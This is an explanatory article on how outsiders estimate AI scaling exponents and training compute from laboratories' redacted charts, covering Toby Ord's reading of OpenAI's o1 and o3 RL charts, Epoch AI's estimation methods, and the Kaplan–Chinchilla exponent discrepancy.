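# How Much Outsiders Can Learn About Frontier AI Scaling from Redacted Laboratory Disclosures

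## What laboratories publish about scaling and what they leave out

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a machine-learning model's error to the resources its developer used to train it. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, error falls smoothly as those resources increase, over such a wide range that a developer can fit the formula to small training runs and predict the result of a much larger one. The companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish some of their evidence about scaling, but they usually omit the numbers on a graph's axis, the names of the models, the amount of computation, or most of the underlying data. Forecasters and overseers try to infer the missing quantities from what remains, though how well this works is disputed.

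### Loss and the scaling exponent

A language model reads text in tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of longer ones, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading the first three words, the model gives some probability to "chocolate", and its error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average error over all the tokens in the text is the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

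OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5 (2022) and about 0.91 for GPT-4 (2023) on its main evaluation dataset, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means GPT-3.5 assigned the correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. The evaluation text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and the same models would score differently on other text, such as novels.

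*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that the loss, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is also the smallest average number of bits per token needed to store the text losslessly using the model. This is why people in the field often describe pretraining as building a compressor. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is equivalent to about 1.3 bits per token.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, puts the first training stage of OpenAI's o3, a model of 2025, at roughly 10^25 of them. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and colleagues trained a large suite of language models and found that the loss falls as a power of compute. A common form of the law adds a floor:

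L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which L approaches as compute grows but never falls below, because even a perfect predictor could not always guess the next word. A is a constant that depends on the units of compute. The scaling exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss, L − E, shrinks as compute grows.

If the exponent α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. If α is 0.15, the factor is 0.71 and the cut is about 29%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining reducible loss by the same percentage, but the absolute reduction is smaller and takes ten times as much additional compute. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, credits these laws with making progress predictable despite diminishing returns.

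### Why outsiders want the exponent

Small differences in α make enormous differences in what a laboratory must spend. If a model has a loss of 0.90 and the irreducible loss is 0.50 (an invented figure, for illustration), the developer must halve the reducible part to reach 0.70. That takes about 100 times the compute at α = 0.15 and about a million times at α = 0.05. If the price per operation stayed the same, the successor to a $100 million training run would cost $10 billion at the higher α and $100 trillion at the lower, which is close to a year's output of the world economy. A higher irreducible loss also increases the compute needed. If it were 0.60, with α still at 0.15, reaching 0.70 would take about 1,500 times the compute instead of 100.

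A target of 0.70 is at the upper end of the window, about 0.68 to 0.70, in which OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities," according to overfeed.news. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by loss and base shared safety standards on it. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Under the proposal, as Kaplan summarized it, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

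An overseer who wants to predict when a company will reach such a limit needs the exponent, the irreducible loss and the growth rate of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year (again an invented rate), the hundredfold increase in the example takes just under three years, and the millionfold increase takes more than eight and a half.

Forecasting capability also requires linking loss to what a model can do. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Outsiders have tested the link on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov fitted a linear formula to 19 of these models. Using only loss and release date, it could predict most of the variation in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. At a fixed loss, scores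 still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, so a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that this necessarily holds for the leading laboratories' closed models.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and effective compute

Scores can rise at a fixed loss because the loss measures only one stage of training, called pretraining. In this stage, the developer starts with a network with random settings, has it predict enormous amounts of text token by token, and adjusts the settings after each error to make the true text more probable. The result is a base model, and the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published are for base models.

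Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The developer gives the model problems and rewards good answers or completed tasks, which makes successful behavior more frequent. Kaplan says this stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code, and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The pretraining loss doesn't reflect any of this. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model its knowledge, and the later stages let it access that knowledge.

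OpenAI's own data show how much the loss can miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the total cost of training the earliest reasoning models, but a chart in the July 2025 launch video for xAI's Grok 4 suggested that RL compute already matched pretraining compute. An exponent for pretraining therefore describes a shrinking share of the training effort.

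Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 3×10^25 of effective compute. Lu similarly argues that C in the scaling law is best read as an abstract amount of work on the model, setting aside many details of how a laboratory does that work. Mowshowitz quotes a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, who thinks that gains in compute efficiency, rather than larger amounts of compute, account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, an outsider who knows only the number of chips in a data center will underestimate how much C has grown.

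### What the laboratories withhold

Laboratories say they withhold numbers because of competition. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's losses "took some consideration" because it gives rivals a clearer picture of where the company stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. To fit their own scaling law, outsiders need both the compute and the loss for each of several training runs that differ in little besides size. Redactions damage these pairs of numbers in different ways.

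Laboratories sometimes report relative units instead of absolute ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots loss against compute on a scale where GPT-4's own training run equals 1. Readers can tell how many times more compute one run used than another, but not how many operations any run took.

OpenAI went further in 2024 when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. It published two charts of scores on a mathematics competition, one showing scores rising with compute used for RL training and the other with compute used for thinking. OpenAI removed every number from the horizontal axes but left the points and their spacing visible. Ord cites the omission as a sign of how reluctant laboratories are to reveal what they spend on RL.

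The loss curves of late 2026 leave out compute, which a scaling law needs, and plot loss against date instead. OpenAI's curve covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from this curve that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs, better algorithms, better data or shorter gaps between models could produce this acceleration. Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published in December, also plots loss against date. Raschka praised OpenAI's release as rare transparency but asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

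Laboratories also leave some plotted models unnamed. OpenAI's curve includes one unnamed internal model, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left out of their fit. In November 2026, METR published a chart of scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, with labels such as "Model 2" and "Model 4". In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) inferred from matching dates that "Model 2" was another version of a model already on sale, and from its timing and high score that "Model 4" belonged to Anthropic's Mythos family. Such guesses may well be right, but without a name, nobody can link a point to other public information about the model, such as its price or an outside estimate of its compute, and a trend line may run through models of quite different sizes.

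The most drastic redaction leaves a finding in place and removes the evidence for it. The main example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data that included measurements of pretraining and RL, the training compute for each, and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). It could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published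 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what evidence is missing, which is more than the o1 charts offer, but they still have no paired compute and loss values to fit a curve to.

### Three views of what the disclosures are worth

Some forecasters think redacted figures still support useful estimates. Ord uses the slopes of the o1 charts to estimate how much compute further RL will take, even though the charts omit some numbers. Mowshowitz thinks it is acceptable if nobody can compare losses across laboratories at first, because the relative path within one family of models initially matters most.

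Critics reply that such estimates mislead because several explanations fit the same few data points. *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes the 2026 bend in OpenAI's curve to two years of ordinary research producing results at once, along with computing capacity that the company had not yet used. Even complete public data can leave the question unsettled. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures of capability, but too many accelerating curves fitted well to determine a precise growth rate.

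The remaining view is that laboratories should give sensitive data to vetted assessors rather than the public, and that these assessors should check a laboratory's conclusions in confidence and publish a verdict. METR produced its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) this way, after Anthropic shared a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

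## The case that redacted figures still support useful estimates

Forecasters usually want to know how much more compute the next improvement will take or when one cost will overtake another. The answers are ratios, so forecasters rarely need to know how many operations a laboratory used on one model. If a score rises by 15 points with every tenfold increase in compute, it does so whether the first point on the chart stands for 10^20 operations or 10^23, so readers can still measure the slope when a laboratory deletes the units from a logarithmic axis. Other evidence can then narrow down the missing scale, and even a rough figure is useful where quantities grow by orders of magnitude.

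### Ord's reading of the o1 chart

The o1 chart, from September 2024, has two panels with no numbers on their horizontal axes. Both show the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. The left panel plots the score against RL compute, and the right panel plots it against inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering, which grows as the model writes longer reasoning.

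In October 2025, Ord judged that both horizontal axes were logarithmic and that each covered almost exactly two orders of magnitude. The redaction made this the riskiest step, but he was right. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, his fuller November 2025 version of the essay, reproduces a copy of the chart on which OpenAI had printed relative compute figures, and these confirm the hundredfold range.

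The vertical axes show the scores. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the model's score from about 33% to 66%, and a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. The data points in each panel lie close to a straight line, so a tenfold increase adds about 16.5 percentage points for RL and 30 for inference. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. Going from 20% to 80% took 100 times the inference compute, so it would take 100², or 10,000, times the RL compute.

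That last step involves some rounding, which matters because the slope is in an exponent. At 16.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 60 points takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times the compute. With so few data points, the uncertainty in the slope is much larger than the rounding error. The step also extends a line that OpenAI showed only between 33% and 66%. Ord presumes that the line is the middle of an S-curve, in which case gains nearer the ends would take more compute than the straight line implies.

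Ord had been more pessimistic about the same chart in January. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he asked whether o1 used inference compute any better than brute force, meaning running a model repeatedly and keeping the best answer. He concluded that the chart provided little evidence, because brute-force results also look fairly straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%, and the chart had neither axis numbers nor a brute-force line for comparison. To answer his October question, he needed only the ratio between two slopes that OpenAI had drawn on matching axes.

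### From 10,000-fold to a million-fold

Ord checked the 10,000-fold figure against a chart from OpenAI's April 2025 launch video for o3. The chart shows o1's score on another version of AIME over three orders of magnitude of training compute, and o3's score over one more. Across all four, the score rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a gain of 60 points takes about 7,400 times the compute. This is much better support than the o1 chart gives, because OpenAI had trained models across nearly the whole range. But the last order of magnitude compares two different models, so the estimate counts any gain from better methods between o1 and o3 as a gain from compute.

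Two further comparisons use the number of tokens that models write while reasoning. If RL has half the slope of inference, then o3's tenfold advantage in RL compute should be worth about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens, and OpenAI's charts show roughly that. GPT-5 matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench (software repairs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute. But that tenfold figure comes from the half-slope rule itself, and he has no separate figure for GPT-5's RL compute with which to test the rule.

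The million-fold estimate depends mostly on assumptions. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before, and Ord wanted to know how much RL would produce a step of that size. He drew on two older studies, one by Andy Jones on board games and one by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, which found 100 times the training compute to be equivalent to roughly 1,000 times the inference compute. Ord doubled those three orders of magnitude to six, which gives 1,000,000 times the RL compute.

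Only the doubling comes from OpenAI's charts. The rest of the estimate assumes that the older trade-off between training and inference applies to reasoning models, and that a slope measured over four orders of magnitude holds over six. Small errors also grow through the calculation. Using the unrounded ratio of the o1 slopes, 1.8 instead of 2, lowers the estimate to below 300,000. Ord calls the estimate an educated guess, which seems fair.

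Whether labs can afford this depends on how much they already spend on RL relative to pretraining. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 raised the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, so the gain added little to the total. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by almost ten.

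Ord's evidence that one company had reached that point was xAI's chart for Grok 4, which has no numbers either. In the comments on Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Peter objected that the chart showed little except that xAI had used more RL than last time. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the argument depends only on RL and pretraining compute being roughly equal. This is a fair defense if xAI drew the bars to scale. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI did give one relative figure, saying that Grok 4 took ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3.

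Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. In October he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the November version he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

### Epoch's reading of the o3 chart

Epoch AI had used the o3 chart in May 2025, five months before Ord, to estimate when RL would catch up with the largest training runs. Epoch first had to work out whether the horizontal axis showed RL compute or all training compute, which the presenters had not explained. It decided that the axis almost certainly showed RL compute, for two reasons. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25% on AIME, a test that leading models struggled with until late 2024. A model with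 that little total training would probably have scored very poorly. And if the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 from models whose pretraining had barely started, which makes little sense.

Epoch knew that o3 had ten times o1's RL compute but not how much either had, so it looked for comparable models with better documentation. DeepSeek's R1 had benchmark scores very similar to o1's, and the Chinese laboratory had published enough about it for Epoch to estimate that its RL used about 6×10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. The estimates were about 10^23 FLOP for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 10^20 for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Epoch gave these two less weight because both companies had first trained their models on reasoning written by other models, which can make a small amount of RL more effective.

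Epoch used a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to help estimate the upper end. He wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL and was working to raise that to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars. By Epoch's conversion, hundreds of millions of dollars buys more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch concluded that o1 and most likely o3 were below the scale of the largest training runs, which exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but probably not by many orders of magnitude.

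That vague answer was still enough for a forecast. If o3 used as much RL compute as R1, RL compute grew tenfold every four months, and the largest training runs grew fourfold a year from 10^26 FLOP, RL would catch up with them in about eleven months. If o3 used only a tenth as much, it would take about five months longer. Epoch predicted that RL might reach the frontier of training compute within a year, and that its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year.

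xAI's chart implied that one company had arrived within two months. For the others the forecast was probably a little early: in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord still saw room for another tenfold increase or so before RL matched pretraining.

### How Epoch estimates undisclosed compute

Epoch maintains a database of AI models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how it fills in training compute that developers do not report. If the model's size and training data are known, it counts operations. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and the backward pass that works out the adjustments takes about four more, so

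compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

with an extra factor if the developer goes through the data more than once. Epoch AI used the same rule for Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion parameters. Microsoft's report described 90 training steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. Epoch guessed 10,000 tokens per attempt from a graph, which makes about 460 million tokens and 4×10^19 FLOP.

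If Epoch knows the hardware instead, it estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed, and the utilization, which is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. OpenAI said that training the largest version of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At a peak of 1.25×10^14 operations a second and a utilization of 30%, that comes to 8.1×10^21 FLOP. Epoch had to assume the 30%, but utilization in large training runs usually varies only from about 30 to 50%.

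RL is harder to estimate this way because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes a utilization of 5 to 20% for RL, a fourfold range, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining.

When neither method is possible, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the score of the model with undisclosed compute. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by hiding the compute of models for which it was known and trying to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For the largest Llama 3 model, the method gave 2.6×10^25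 FLOP against a true 3.8×10^25, but for DeepSeek-V2 it gave more than four times the true figure.

Epoch does not apply this method to o1 or o3, because a reasoning model's score also depends on how long it spends reasoning. Epoch still lists both among models above 10^25 FLOP, without giving a figure, on the grounds that OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips for a training run of that size. Estimates derived from benchmark scores also cannot serve as evidence of how scores depend on compute, so Epoch tells users to exclude them from such analyses.

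Each entry in the database has a confidence grade representing a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of the lowest grade, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. The central estimate is 2.1×10^25 FLOP, so the grade taken literally implies a range from about 7×10^23 to 6.5×10^26. That is precise enough to place GPT-4 on a chart covering decades of AI, but too wide for fitting a scaling exponent to three or four models.

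### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), calls the comparison of slopes interesting but recommends taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because OpenAI had removed the axis numbers, there were few data points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders cannot see.

Epoch's more important objection is that a better training method can make the slope steeper. It cites experiments in which a method called ScaleRL gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, a common RL algorithm, though these experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI doubled its slope in the same way, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold and RL would scale as well as inference. Epoch thinks OpenAI had little reason to economize on RL compute at the time of o1 and o3, when it was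 a small part of the cost, and has probably improved its methods a good deal since.

Academic work partly supports both sides. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which introduced ScaleRL, curves fitted to the early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely matched its final performance, so RL performance can be regular enough to extrapolate. The same experiments showed that methods approach different performance ceilings, and that the method that performs better at low compute can perform worse at high compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute also depends on how the base model was pretrained, so a slope measured on o1 may not apply to its successors.

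Estimates are also less reliable when they extrapolate far beyond the data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to scores against the logarithm of RL compute. Both fitted very well, but their predictions in mathematics were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute used for the fit. Ord's 10,000-fold figure mostly avoids this problem because the o3 chart covers four orders of magnitude, but the million-fold figure extends beyond that range.

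Ord had also attributed the shallow slope to RL yielding less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. One commenter pointed out that a constant inefficiency only shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis. To flatten the curve, RL would have to become less efficient as training goes on, for example because the model's answers get longer. Ord agreed that his explanation did not quite account for the slope and tried to repair it by noting that R1's answers had lengthened steadily during training. Total compute therefore grew with the square of the number of training steps, so 100 times the compute gave only ten times the steps, which alone would halve the slope.

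The commenter accepted the calculation but expected that, in the long run, RL would need only 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of extra compute as pretraining, rather than the three times implied by Ord's figures. On that guess, the equivalent of a GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute, rather than a million times as much.

Another commenter argued that the comparison with inference misses the purpose of RL, which is to let models do things they couldn't do before with any amount of extra thinking. Ord replied that RL does this largely by letting a model make good use of longer reasoning, which somebody must then pay for every time the model runs. He admitted that one sentence in his conclusion was stronger than he intended. In the October essay it reads "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence", and in the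 November version "may have lost" became "may be losing".

Epoch replied that costs fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. Epoch estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, so the burden Ord describes would be temporary for any given task.

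### How the prediction has fared

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), a reader asked Ord what would count as evidence against his view. Ord said he expected "a bit of slowdown this year" and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He added that better methods and a lump of new computing capacity would make 2026 messy.

Epoch AI and METR both found a speed-up in 2026 rather than the predicted slowdown. The prediction seems to have failed partly because Ord assumed that the scaling of pretraining had stalled, a premise he did not take from the o1 chart. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* had described the stall as a pause that would last until companies finished building larger data centers. A commenter called Sharmake similarly argued under Ord's essay that GPT-4.5 had disappointed people because it increased compute by about 15 times instead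 of the usual 100. Ord thought the loss might well still be on trend but that its practical value had diminished. In early 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, and capabilities improved faster too.

RL also continues to improve models. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, from July 2026, calls it the most important scaling law for improving AI today. Microsoft AI (2026) reported that its MAI-Thinking-1 model kept improving log-linearly over many thousands of RL steps, including on AIME. These results are compatible with Ord's reading, because he described the same log-linear trend and claimed that each further gain along it would become too expensive.

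According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If RL compute can now grow only as fast as Anthropic's budget, a tenfold increase takes roughly 20 months. At the slope on the o3 chart, compute alone would then add about nine points a year to scores on a test like AIME. Either the slope has become steeper since o3, or most of the recent progress has come from pretraining, better algorithms and better data. RL compute figures and scores for the 2026 models could settle the question, but the laboratories have not published them.

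## The case that such estimates mislead

Skeptics doubt that even complete data would settle the question, because laboratories that had it have still got scaling exponents badly wrong. One such mistake shaped how the industry trained its largest models for about two years. An outsider with a redacted chart sees only the runs that a company chose to plot, and often has to fit a single line to models that the company trained in different ways.

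### A wrong exponent from complete data

A developer with a fixed compute budget must divide it between the size of the model and the amount of training text. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, doubling the model's size halves the text it can be trained on. As the budget C grows, the best number of parameters grows as C^a and the best number of tokens as C^(1−a). The allocation exponent a is distinct from α, which describes the loss, but researchers estimate both from the same training runs.

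Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They estimated *a*, the exponent relating optimal model size to compute, at 0.73. The paper reported trends that held over as many as eight orders of magnitude of compute, with no sign of bending at the upper end. It advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on larger models, and developers followed that advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

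Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and got a very different answer. Their three methods gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, in *Chinchilla scaling*, later found problems with the third estimate, and their revised estimate was consistent with the other two. To test the result, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

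For a training run 1,000 times larger, the two exponents imply:

1,000^0.73 ≈ 155 times the parameters and 1,000^0.27 ≈ 6.5 times the tokens

1,000^0.50 ≈ 32 times the parameters and 32 times the tokens

If Chinchilla's exponent is right, a developer who follows the older one will train a model about five times too large on a fifth of the text it needs.

The two studies also reported different exponents for how loss falls with compute. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) compare 0.057 from the 2020 study with 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla. Part of the gap arises because the 2020 team assumed no irreducible loss, so its exponent describes the whole loss, while Chinchilla's describes only the part above the irreducible loss. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to generate artificial training curves for models in the 2020 size range. When they counted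 compute as the 2020 team had and fitted a curve without irreducible loss, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 2020 figure.

An exponent is of little use without its formula. With an exponent of 0.05 and an irreducible loss of 0.50, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.70 takes about a million times as much compute. If the same exponent comes from a formula with no irreducible loss, that step takes only about 150 times as much. A reader who puts a correct exponent into the wrong formula can therefore misjudge the compute needed by a factor of nearly 7,000.

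### The details that moved the exponent

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the gap in the allocation exponent over more than 900 training runs, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They copied the main features of the 2020 setup and then corrected it step by step. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web pages:

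| Training setup | Exponent a | R² of the fit | Best model size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 0.999 | 3 trillion parameters |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.998 | 787 billion |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 | 0.993 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 | 183 billion |
| Optimizer tuned instead, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 | 77 billion |

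The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The 2020 team left this layer out when it counted operations. In Porian and colleagues' models, that omits roughly 10% of the compute for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Because the omitted share varies with model size, it changes the slope of the fitted line as well as its position, and counting the layer lowered the exponent by 0.13.

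Warmup is the opening phase of training, when the developer gradually raises the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model. The 2020 team used 3,000 steps of warmup, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. At small compute budgets, training ended soon after warmup, so the models performed worse than they would have with a shorter one. Matching the warmup to model size took off another 0.10. Tuning the learning rate, the batch size (the amount of text per adjustment) and one other optimizer setting for each model size took off roughly the last 0.10.

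Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the rate later in training. Correcting it moved the exponent by only 0.03, so their explanation for the gap was mostly wrong, although their exponent was the better one. Pearce and Song started from Chinchilla's formula and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78 by changing only how parameters were counted and the range of model sizes. But the 2020 team's raw runs had given 0.88, which the team adjusted to 0.73 to allow for batch size. Porian and colleagues argue that Pearce and Song's result was close to the adjusted figure because they had missed the warmup problem.

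A graph would not have revealed any of this, because each of the five sets of points lies almost perfectly on a straight line, and the copy of the 2020 setup fits best. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 0.85, far from 0.50, because the interval reflects only the scatter around the line and not the choice of training setup.

Forecasters can fairly reply that these faults fade as models grow. The last layer becomes a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warmup eventually becomes short enough, and tuning matters less. Frontier models are far larger than the models these errors distorted. The errors also affected the loss less than the allocation. Porian and colleagues found that the lowest loss at each budget was almost the same in the copied setup as in the fully corrected one, because the undercounted compute happened to offset the poor training of the small models. The faulty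 runs would therefore have predicted the loss well within that range of budgets, but only the tuned runs gave good extrapolations beyond it.

### Which runs readers get to see

Companies choose which models, tests and ranges of compute to put on a chart, and those choices affect the slope. Suppose a laboratory trains four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and gets reducible losses of 0.50, 0.40, 0.32 and 0.30. A straight-line fit to all four on logarithmic axes gives α = 0.076, but if the laboratory leaves out the disappointing last run, the fit gives 0.097. Halving the reducible loss then appears to take about 1,300 times the compute instead of 8,900.

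Dropping a weak run can also make the slope shallower. If the losses from smallest model to largest are 0.60, 0.40, 0.32 and 0.256, the smallest model is the weak one. Fitting all four points gives α = 0.121, while fitting only the three largest models gives 0.097. In both cases readers see three points on a perfectly straight line with the same slope, and they cannot tell whether the missing run would have made it steeper or shallower. A forecaster who assumes that companies hide their expensive failures can treat a published slope as an upper limit only if the company has not also dropped weak small runs.

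Leaving training runs out of an analysis is often good practice. In experiments with small artificial networks, *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) excluded the three smallest of eight sizes from its fits because very small networks often depart from a power law. It lists the sizes, so readers can dispute the exclusion. OpenAI's loss curve plots 13 models, but readers cannot tell from it how many others the company trained in the same years.

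The range of the data can also determine the estimate. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) refitted scaling laws using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and then only runs with at least 22 (Chinchilla's rule of thumb is 20). For budgets above 10^22 FLOP, the estimated optimum was below 18 in the first fit and above 22 in the second.

The loss is sensitive in the same way. When Porian and colleagues added two points to one of their loss curves, α fell from 0.106 to 0.092 and the estimated irreducible loss fell from 2.01 to 1.68. Both fits come from the same experiment, but the first implies that no amount of compute gets the loss down to 2.01, while the second implies that about 2×10^26 FLOP would. Neither prediction is reliable, because the data stop near 10^20 FLOP.

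### A new recipe for each model

A scaling experiment usually keeps the training recipe fixed while compute varies. But companies change the architecture, the data and the training methods from one model to the next, so successive models do not lie on one scaling curve.

The change from the 2020 allocation rule to Chinchilla's shows how much this can distort an exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives formulas for the model size and token count that the older rule recommends at any compute budget. Readers can combine these formulas with the corrected Chinchilla constants, which Pearce and Song list, to calculate the loss under each rule.

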